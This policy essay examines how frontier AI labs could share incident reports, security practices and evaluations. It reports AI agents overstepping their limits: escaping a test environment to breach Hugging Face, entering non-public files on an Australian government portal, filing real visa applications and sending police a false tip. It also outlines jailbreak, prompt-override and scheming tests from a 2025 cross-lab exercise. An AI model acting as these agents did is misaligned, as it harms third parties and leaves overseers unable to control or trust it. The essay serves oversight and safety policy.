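On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had also begun using the Forum to share information about what the labs regard as industrial-scale attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report does not mention Meta, Amazon or Microsoft as participants.

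The companies want to detect distillation more reliably, identify who is behind it and stop those users. The report compares this with the way security firms share data on attacks, but it does not list what the labs send each other. Presumably they share patterns such as groups of accounts that ask huge numbers of similar questions. By combining their data, three labs may find that what looked like a busy customer to one of them is part of a network querying all of their models.

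Labs have an unusually strong commercial motive for this exchange. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year. When a cheap copy takes customers from all three labs, each gains if the others help to stop it. Copies also often lack the original's safeguards, so stopping them serves safety as well as profit.

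The same motive makes the exchange harder to defend in law, and the labs were unsure what antitrust guidance let them share to counter competition from China. If three competitors trade descriptions of suspicious behaviour and each decides alone what to do, they are close to ordinary cybersecurity practice, but a court could see a joint boycott if they agree on a list of customers that none of them will serve. Distillation also fits the 2025 agreement somewhat loosely, because the agreement's "threats" involve unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. A distiller may open an ordinary account, pay for it and then break the terms of service.

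President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, partly to deal with distillation. Firms in other industries, including banking and electricity, use such centres to swap security warnings. Government backing might reassure the labs' lawyers, but it would also bring officials closer to the exchange, which labs have other reasons to be wary of.

### Who knew what in 2026

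In several incidents in 2026, an AI system broke the rules without an outside attacker directing it. The 2025 agreement mentions "model autonomy" as a capability of concern, but most of its examples are about people attacking models. The dates below show how slowly the people affected learned of the 2026 incidents.

| Incident | When the agent acted | When the lab found out | When the affected party knew |
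|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own discovery |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October, from Anthropic |

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until four days later, according to its technical report of August 2026, and it then contained them. It later disclosed its role, calling the episode an "unprecedented incident" (Science Media Centre, *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*). It also notified European Union authorities. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published their investigations. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says the voluntary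 investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions open.

The news quickly prompted other developers to look for similar problems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that these developers soon found incidents nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic, for instance, announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. This is good evidence that a warning from one lab can help another, even when their models differ. But the labs got this warning from a public scandal. The three statements the Frontier Model Forum lists on its information-sharing page all date from before the breach, so they cannot show whether members received anything earlier or more useful through the private channel.

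The Medicare case went worse. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Services Australia, a government agency, runs its statistics portal. On 18 June an experimental OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials did not believe the model had seen personal information, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

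OpenAI said it discovered the access only in August, during a check for misaligned behaviour by its models. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September, after a weekend. A minister heard next, and then Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles press reports, adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email arrived.

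Two separate failures account for the 84 days between the access and the email. OpenAI discovered the access on 1 August at the earliest, at least 44 days after it happened, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A legal deadline would normally start when a company discovers an incident, so it could have shortened only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring. The message then spent five days inside the Australian government, a smaller problem that a proper contact point could mostly solve.

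OpenAI was not unusual in this. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to detect it. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Both figures come from a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security firm Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and he thinks the true number is above 80. The higher figure is his own tally, and his company sells security services, but the dates of the individual cases are easier to verify.

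By his count, about half of those incidents reached an outside party. A clearing house for labs would not have directly helped a hospital, police force or government agency, because none of them would be a member. Labs would still need to notify victims separately, usually before telling rivals how the agent misbehaved.

### Why labs hold back

An honest incident report records what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that these details would be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to write less, or to wait until they are certain of every fact.

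Embarrassment also discourages labs from sharing, because customers who read about one lab's failures may move to a competitor that has had just as many and kept them private. This concern could grow as labs sell shares to the public, which Anthropic filed to do in October 2026. Reports can also start investigations that occupy senior staff for months, whatever the outcome. Much of the evidence belongs partly to customers, because it sits in their conversations or on their systems, and a lab may have promised to keep it confidential.

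These costs are missing from the contribution rule, s + p·v − d − k > 0, which counts only the safety gain, the expected return, the competitive loss and the cost of handling. Let q be the added chance that someone uses the report against the lab, and F the cost to the lab if that happens. The lab now contributes only if

s + p·v − d − k − q·F > 0

In the invented incident-data example, the first four terms came to 5.2. If a damaging lawsuit or investigation would cost the lab 100, the lab keeps quiet once the probability of one, q, rises above 5.2%. At 10%, the result is 5.2 − 10 = −4.8. If a legal protection cut the risk to 2%, the result would be 3.2 and the lab would share again. A small legal risk can therefore stop an otherwise worthwhile exchange, even when the rivals trust one another.

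Limits on how regulators may use a report can reduce the legal risk of disclosing an incident. Australia already has "limited use" protections in some areas, and a parliamentary committee has recommended expanding them to restrict authorities from using an AI company's voluntary disclosures as evidence against it. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which would spare a company some penalties if it reported early and candidly. These protections should not let a company that ignored repeated warnings escape punishment by reporting promptly afterwards.

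Anonymous reports reduce at least the part of F that comes from bad publicity, and they suit near misses best because nobody has been hurt and nobody needs compensation. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance that defines near misses. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A control near miss falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither term covers actions that an outside attacker directs, so jailbreaks are excluded. The common definition makes it easier for labs to compare their records.

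Hoefer describes a control incident in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident itself. Labs can't tell from one incident whether agents tend to seek out the real system when a practice one breaks, but they could find out if several of them pooled similar records.

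A protected clearing house could combine these remedies by taking reports in confidence, removing names and passing on the lessons under legal protection. Labs' willingness to report may depend on who runs it. The October guidance lets labs send reports to NIST, which writes standards and does not punish companies, and to the NSA, an intelligence agency. Separately, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. After its dispute with the government over military use of its models, Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to describe its worst failures to that department.

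### What aviation's system does

American aviation has run a scheme of this kind since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

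Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew who see something dangerous can report it to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, contact the reporter if they need to know more, and remove details that would identify anyone. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing. Then they warn the people who can fix any urgent hazard and add the anonymous account to a database that anyone can search.

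The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, pays for the system but does not receive the names. It has promised not to use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days, if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean recent record. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report, besides safety. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year.

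An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system could have helped in the Medicare case. An OpenAI employee who saw the problem in August could have filed a report within ten days, and a neutral office could have sent the other labs an anonymous warning by early September. Those labs would then have known to check whether their own research agents had been entering government sites. Australia would still have needed a separate notice, because the aviation system does not inform victims.

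Aviation incident reporting is an imperfect model for AI labs. It covers hundreds of thousands of people, so removing a name hides the reporter. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and most specialists could guess which one had lost control of 1,200 agents. The information in a lab also belongs to the company, and an employee who reports it without permission may break a contract. Individual reporting would therefore need legal protection for staff as well as for firms.

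Airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a hazard for one crew is usually a hazard for the next. Labs, however, build their own models and test environments. A lesson from one lab may still carry over to another, as it did after the Hugging Face breach, but a report stripped of every technical detail may be too vague to act on. An account of what an AI agent managed to do can also reveal how capable it is, whereas a pilot's report reveals nothing about how to build a better aeroplane.

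A confidential channel for reporting near misses would not be enough by itself, partly because labs can only report incidents they notice. Pilots generally know when they have nearly crashed, but OpenAI did not know for weeks that its model had entered the Medicare portal. Aviation also backs up voluntary reporting with a compulsory system, in which airlines must report accidents and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them independently. AI has no equivalent of that board.

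### When notification becomes a duty

Australia is trying to build part of the compulsory layer. After the Medicare incident, the government ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked reviewers to consider reporting thresholds, pathways and the duties of AI firms. On 10 November 2026, Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* describes a duty to report immediately when models go rogue. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, and officials will consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent a model from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

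Notification is one of six proposed duties. Companies would also have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and adapt as standards change. The plan has no draft law behind it yet. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, lists what remains open:

- which companies count as frontier AI companies, and whether the test turns on computing power, capability or revenue;
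- what counts as an incident, and how fast "rapidly" is;
- how large the penalties will be, and whether they will reach directors;
- whether limited-use protections will cover what companies put in their reports.

The government's announcement did not mention limited-use protections, although the government had accepted the review's recommendation to explore them. Their absence could matter more than the length of the deadline, because companies under a strict duty to report without protection may report promptly but disclose as little as the law allows. According to HeadTopics' compilation, companies that report on time can expect some relief from penalties, but the details will depend on legislation.

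OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and conceded that disclosure was currently voluntary, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. A common duty suits a lab that already discloses breaches, because its less open rivals would face the same embarrassment.

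Other jurisdictions have had reporting rules for longer, with different triggers and deadlines.

| Jurisdiction | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
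| New York, from January 2027 | State authorities | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |
| European Union | The EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The Hugging Face breach shows how strongly incident reporting depends on the threshold that triggers it. GovAI reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, although hundreds of agents had attacked another company. The EU did receive a notice, but its rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. California will at least publish anonymous yearly summaries from 2027, but these will share information slowly and in fairly little detail.

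GovAI would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would require that lessons reach the rest of the industry. The Forum fears that broad definitions would produce so many trivial reports that serious warnings would be missed. That concern is reasonable if every anomaly must be reported, but the disclosed incidents of 2026 number in the dozens, and aviation handles far more reports every year. A narrow duty to report serious near misses, with protection for candid accounts and a voluntary channel for less serious events, would meet most of the Forum's objection.

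Governments seem to be moving towards wider duties. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) covers proposals Governor Gavin Newsom published on 18 November to expand incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model. On the same day, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, named the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in UK law.

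Even a good rule for frontier labs would miss some incidents. In their response to New York's new regulation, Matias and Zhang cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Anyone can run such models on their own machines, so a real worm of this kind might leave no trace in any lab's records, in which case the first reports would have to come from its victims.

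## Security practices

Besides incident reports, labs could pool the measures that prevent incidents, the most important of which protect a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT‑4 cost about $78 million, but that someone with a copy of a comparable model could produce about 750 words for less than half a cent, which is why thieves would want the weights. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

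### What a lab has to protect

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device. Strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another, so a lab has to defend against several kinds at once.

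- Guarding the weights: the lab keeps few copies, encrypts them and stores them on closely watched servers. Staff who need a model reach it through software that makes the file hard to copy.
- Limiting insider access: the lab cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and makes a second person approve sensitive steps. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.
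- Securing the supply chain: labs depend on chips, cloud services and a great deal of software that other people wrote, and an attacker can tamper with any of these before the lab receives them.
- Containing AI agents: the lab runs agents in closed environments and limits what they can reach. RAND's 2024 analysis concerned human thieves, but an agent at work on a lab's code may have much the same access as an employee. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a closed test environment.

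The training recipe is harder to guard than the weights. According to a RAND report, this know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab cannot secure it in one place.

### Three layers of security knowledge

Rival labs can share security knowledge such as ways to limit how fast data can leave their secure servers. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the servers can send out 100 megabytes a second, a thief needs about five and a half hours to copy them. A limit of 1 megabyte a second raises that to 23 days, which gives staff time to notice.

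| Layer | In this example | Can rivals pool it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards: what a good control achieves | Nobody can copy the weights out before staff detect it | Yes, even in public |
| Designs and tools: how to build the control | Hardware that enforces the limit, and a test of whether it works | Mostly |
| Live configurations: what a given lab runs, and its gaps | The limit this lab has set, and a connection where it does not yet apply | No, except with a trusted tester |

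Labs can help write security standards while revealing almost nothing about themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, sets out requirements for AI data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. Any lab or attacker can read its first revision, but it does not reveal the details of any particular building.

A design reveals more, because it shows an attacker what to expect. Even so, a control that works only while attackers are ignorant of it is weak, and outside experts often find mistakes that its builders missed. Secrecy matters most for the live configuration. RAND's recommendations for the higher security levels include treating the details of the defences around the weights as sensitive information.

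### RAND's five levels

RAND also created the usual scale for rating a lab's security. It has five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
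| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Near-total isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

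The most capable states can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they give only a handful of targets the priority that SL5 assumes. RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. Their opinions on higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a determined superpower. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered cheap and very effective and others useless and disruptive.

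Labs can agree most easily on basic security standards, which most competent firms already follow, but joint research would be most useful on the expensive standards, where agreement is hardest.

Labs do not usually rate themselves on this scale in public. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explained the levels but could offer only the speaker's personal estimate, because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". Labs do publish targets and partial descriptions. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, which is closest to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended controls between roughly SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous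 a model's abilities were, but neither this framework nor Anthropic's announcement proves that the defences work.

Anthropic was more candid about a different kind of protection, the safeguards that stop customers misusing a model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model with the hacking skill of its Mythos Preview.

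### Joint work so far

Two industry bodies work on the shared layers. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on basic security practices in 2024, and its members share information about vulnerabilities and signs of attack through a channel they set up in 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, is broader. Its founders include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with chip makers and security firms. In late 2025 it released guidance on responding to AI incidents and on signing models, which means attaching a cryptographic signature to a model file so that recipients can tell whether someone has altered it.

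Model signing is a good example of work worth pooling. A signature is useful only if recipients know how to check it, so every firm benefits when others adopt the same method. The coalition writes largely for companies that build or use AI systems of any size. Its guidance can help prevent supply-chain tampering but does much less to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier lab's weights.

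### Why one lab's security matters to the others

Someone who steals one lab's model can use it to help attack other labs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone who stole a model like that could run it without filters against the software that every other lab uses.

Suppose that six labs each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is

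1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26.5%

The total falls only to 24.6% if one lab halves its own risk, but to 14.1% if all six do. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lab with excellent defences still has reason to help its competitors improve theirs.

In the contribution rule, s is large because every lab gains when a rival is harder to steal from. The competitive loss, d, is fairly small. A good security record has some competitive value because businesses prefer a supplier they trust with their data, but few customers choose a model for the details of its developer's security practices.

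Pooling would also save money, especially at the highest security levels. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would let a lab serve a model to customers while protecting its weights. Six labs could share the cost of developing this hardware instead of each paying for its own version. A chip maker would probably also take one shared request from six large buyers more seriously than six slightly different ones.

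### Shared designs share their flaws

The strongest reason for caution is that a flaw in a shared design could expose every lab that uses it. Attackers value flaws in widely used software more because they can use them against many targets. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Twenty-one high-severity flaws in OpenSSL came to light in the nine years after its flaws began to receive severity ratings. Attackers reportedly exploited a separate OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, for months before it was made public in 2014.

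Suppose the six labs in the example each halve their separate risk to 2.5% by adopting one design, but each year there is a 3% chance that someone finds a flaw in it and steals from all six.

| | Separate designs | Shared design |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lab loses its weights | 26.5% | 16.7% |
| A given lab loses its weights | 5% | 5.4% |
| All six lose their weights | Almost 0% | About 3% |

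The shared design makes an attacker less likely to obtain any frontier model, which is probably what matters most to the public. But each lab's own weights are slightly more likely to be stolen, so a lab that considers only those would refuse to adopt it. If the chance of a common flaw were 2%, each lab's risk would fall to about 4.5% and the conflict with the public interest would disappear. Joint designs therefore need unusually thorough testing before the labs adopt them.

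At SL1, RAND recommends established products, because a firm that writes its own security software is more likely to add flaws than to remove them. At SL5, it recommends strict limits on outside suppliers, with software and hardware coming from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source. This suggests that labs should share freely at the lower levels and keep more variety at the higher ones. At SL5, they could use a common design for some of the eight layers and build the others separately, so that a flaw in a shared layer would not compromise the whole system.

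A shared file of six labs' live configurations would list their defences and unrepaired gaps. It would be more valuable to an attacker than anything a single lab holds, and many more people would see it. The labs would gain little from it, since they can't repair one another's networks.

Outside testers could partly solve this problem. For SL3, RAND recommends tests by an elite external team with access to a lab's designs and code. If several labs hired the same team, it could learn which mistakes were common and pass on general warnings without naming any lab. The team would then know a great deal about every lab, so it would need very strong security.

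### Sharing the lock without the weapon

The United States faced a related problem when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, the nuclear locks described earlier as a case where a leader gained from sharing. It could safely share these designs with a rival because they explained how the locks worked without revealing the codes for any American weapon or how to build a warhead.

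Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were also simple enough to explain safely. Many AI safeguards would be too. A lab can describe two-person approval or a limit on outgoing data without mentioning its model. Other safeguards are more closely tied to the model. A system that keeps weights encrypted while the chips are using them may have to match the way the lab divides its model among those chips, so a full description could reveal something about the model's structure.

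The US gained only if the Soviet Union installed better locks, and giving away a design could not guarantee that. A lab that receives a good design may likewise decide that it is too slow or expensive to use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic applied a similar idea to a model in Project Glasswing, which it launched on 7 April 2026. It judged the model, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received access.

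Some of these partners compete with Anthropic, and Google does so directly with Gemini. Anthropic did not have to give them the weights, because partners send requests to the model and receive answers, either from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

- Partners use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and testing their own systems.
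- Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants pay $25 for every million tokens they send and $125 for every million they receive, a token being roughly three-quarters of a word.
- Partners share information and good practice with one another "to the extent they're able".
- Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It benefits from their work because its own systems run on much of the same open-source software. In the contribution rule, this benefit is a gain from s that does not depend on partners sharing anything in return.

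### What Glasswing found

Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

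Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each stage. The scans turned up 6,202 suspected flaws that the model rated as serious. People had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as claimed. Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

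That is only 14%. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without details. The post also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic explained the low figure by noting that the usual 90 days for repairs had not passed, that some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, and that volunteers were overloaded, some of whom had asked it to slow down. These reasons are plausible, and publishing the details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But they also mean that outsiders could not yet check the headline figure of 10,000.

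The results suggest that money and skilled people for repairs are now scarcer than tools for finding flaws. Labs could pool the money and people without revealing any of their secrets. Glasswing has moved a little in this direction. Anthropic offers trusted security teams the tools that it and its partners built for the work, and Cisco has published the specification of its system for others to copy. Both belong to the layer of designs and tools.

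In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Each must meet security requirements before it gets access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

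### The competition objection

In an April 2026 article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Madhavi Singh warned that Glasswing might break Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Members of the consortium get a powerful tool and exchange useful lessons, while their competitors get neither. Google could secure its browser before rival browser makers could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike could improve while smaller security firms waited. If competitors acted together to keep others out, a court might treat it as a group boycott. Singh also noted that AI companies have overstated dangers before, and that nobody had explained how Anthropic chose the members.

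Glasswing's defenders can point out that some restriction was the purpose of the project. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticised how little the public was told, but described the limited release as in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged. If everyone had received the model at once, attackers would have had it as soon as the people repairing the software. Anthropic has since widened access, and has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools.

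Some of the early examples look weaker now. Mozilla's Firefox competes with Google's browser, and by May Mozilla had used Mythos to repair it. A company that chooses its own customers is usually on safer legal ground than competitors who agree to shut someone out, so the legal risk depends largely on whether the partners had any say in who else could join. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that regulators should ask whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for instance by excluding rivals, rather than whether competitors are formally coordinating.

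The part of Singh's objection about the head start still holds. A smaller security firm that waited months may have permanently lost customers, even if it eventually got the same tool. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations for its own restricted models, so the concern applied to both labs.

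Singh proposes a business review letter from the Department of Justice, which could limit how long the exclusivity lasts, what members exchange and what they use the model for. The department issued such letters quickly to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Open entry would also help. In its comments to the competition agencies, ICLE asked for favourable treatment of safety-standards work that remains "open and nondiscriminatory", a condition that would be hard for an invitation-only programme to meet.

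Anthropic moved closer to open entry on 6 October 2026, when it expanded a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members will move into the level called Specialized Access. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, though it suggested at the launch that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to run the work. If that body also set the entry requirements, neither Anthropic nor its partners could use them to keep out a competitor.

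## Evaluation tools, cross-lab testing and common standards

Before a lab can decide who may use a model like Mythos Preview, it has to find out what the model can do. Every frontier lab runs evaluations to find this out, and the labs separately build many similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to pooling this work in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models. The two labs and Google have been planning a common standards body since July 2026.

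### The six parts of an evaluation

A test of whether a model can break into a poorly protected server has six parts, and rival labs can share some of them much more easily than others.

| Part | In this example | Can rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness: the software that runs the test | A program that connects the model to a practice network and records its commands | Yes, even in public |
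| Task set | 50 practice servers with known flaws | Partly, because it loses value as more people see it |
| Elicitation method | The prompts, tools and number of attempts the model gets | They can describe it, but the best methods are valuable |
| Grader | A check that the model retrieved a hidden file | Mostly |
| Model access | The model with its safety filters switched off | Only on agreed terms |
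| Interpretation | Whether 12 successes out of 50 make the model too dangerous to release | They can share the reasoning, but joint release decisions are legally risky |

Labs already have a shared harness in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released as open-source software in May 2024. An Inspect test combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. The solver can ask for a single reply or give the model tools and let it work for hours. Testers can run the same test on another company's model by changing little more than the model's name. They can also confine the model's commands to a closed container.

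Labs reveal almost nothing by using the same harness, because it contains no secrets about their models, and they get fairer comparisons. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in a harness it had built for Claude, and two of them made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Such errors do more damage on long tasks. If each tool request had a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, a task with 20 requests would fail for that reason alone about 18% of the time. The main danger of a common harness is that a bug could distort every lab's results in the same way, though having more users also makes someone more likely to notice it.

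Task sets are harder to share because a model can learn the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 problems unaided and then trains on 30 of them, chosen at random. It would have solved about 12 of those 30 anyway, so learning the answers raises its score by about 18, to about 58, although its ability has not improved. This can happen without cheating, because published questions spread across the web and end up in training data.

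Labs can get round this by publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private. One lab can also run its private test on another's model and report the score. But the company hosting the model could still collect the prompts, because they pass through its servers. Sealed hardware that hides the questions from the host and the weights from the tester might eventually solve this.

The method of elicitation can greatly change a score. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, it will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. Two testers could therefore report 10% and 65% for the same model, and both would be right. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. To benefit fully from ten attempts, however, someone has to pick out a successful one. A lab with a good method of doing so can also use it to give paying customers better answers,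 and a rival could learn such a method from shared elicitation techniques.

Labs can describe how hard they tried to elicit a model's capabilities without sharing their best techniques. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that outside evaluations disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. With that information, readers can at least tell whether two scores are comparable.

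Graders are often AI models, since people can't read thousands of transcripts. Labs can share them fairly safely, though a lab that knows exactly how a grader works could train its model to game it. Sharing hand-graded examples would also be useful, because each lab could then measure how often its own grader is wrong.

Rival labs can compare how they interpret a result, including which scores worry them and why. They have to be more careful about agreeing not to release any model that scores above a certain level, because that raises the same antitrust problems as any joint limit on output.

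### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The 2025 exercise involved all six parts and is the best evidence of how cross-lab testing works between direct competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the tests in June and early July and published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1, along with o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that work through a problem in a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

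The labs tested each other's models through public developer APIs, without sharing weights. Each lab relaxed some of the external safety filters that would have blocked the other's tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, whereas people using ChatGPT or the Claude app would also have encountered the filters.

OpenAI (2025) ran four groups of tests.

- Instruction hierarchy: whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, for example by coaxing it to reveal a password.
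- Jailbreaks: 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 disguises each, such as a translation or a false claim of permission, and a separate test in which users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answers.
- Hallucination: factual questions that tempt a model to make something up, with web browsing switched off.
- Scheming: 13 staged situations, built with the evaluation firm Apollo Research, in which a model could gain by breaking a rule and lying about it. Each model went through each situation 100 times.

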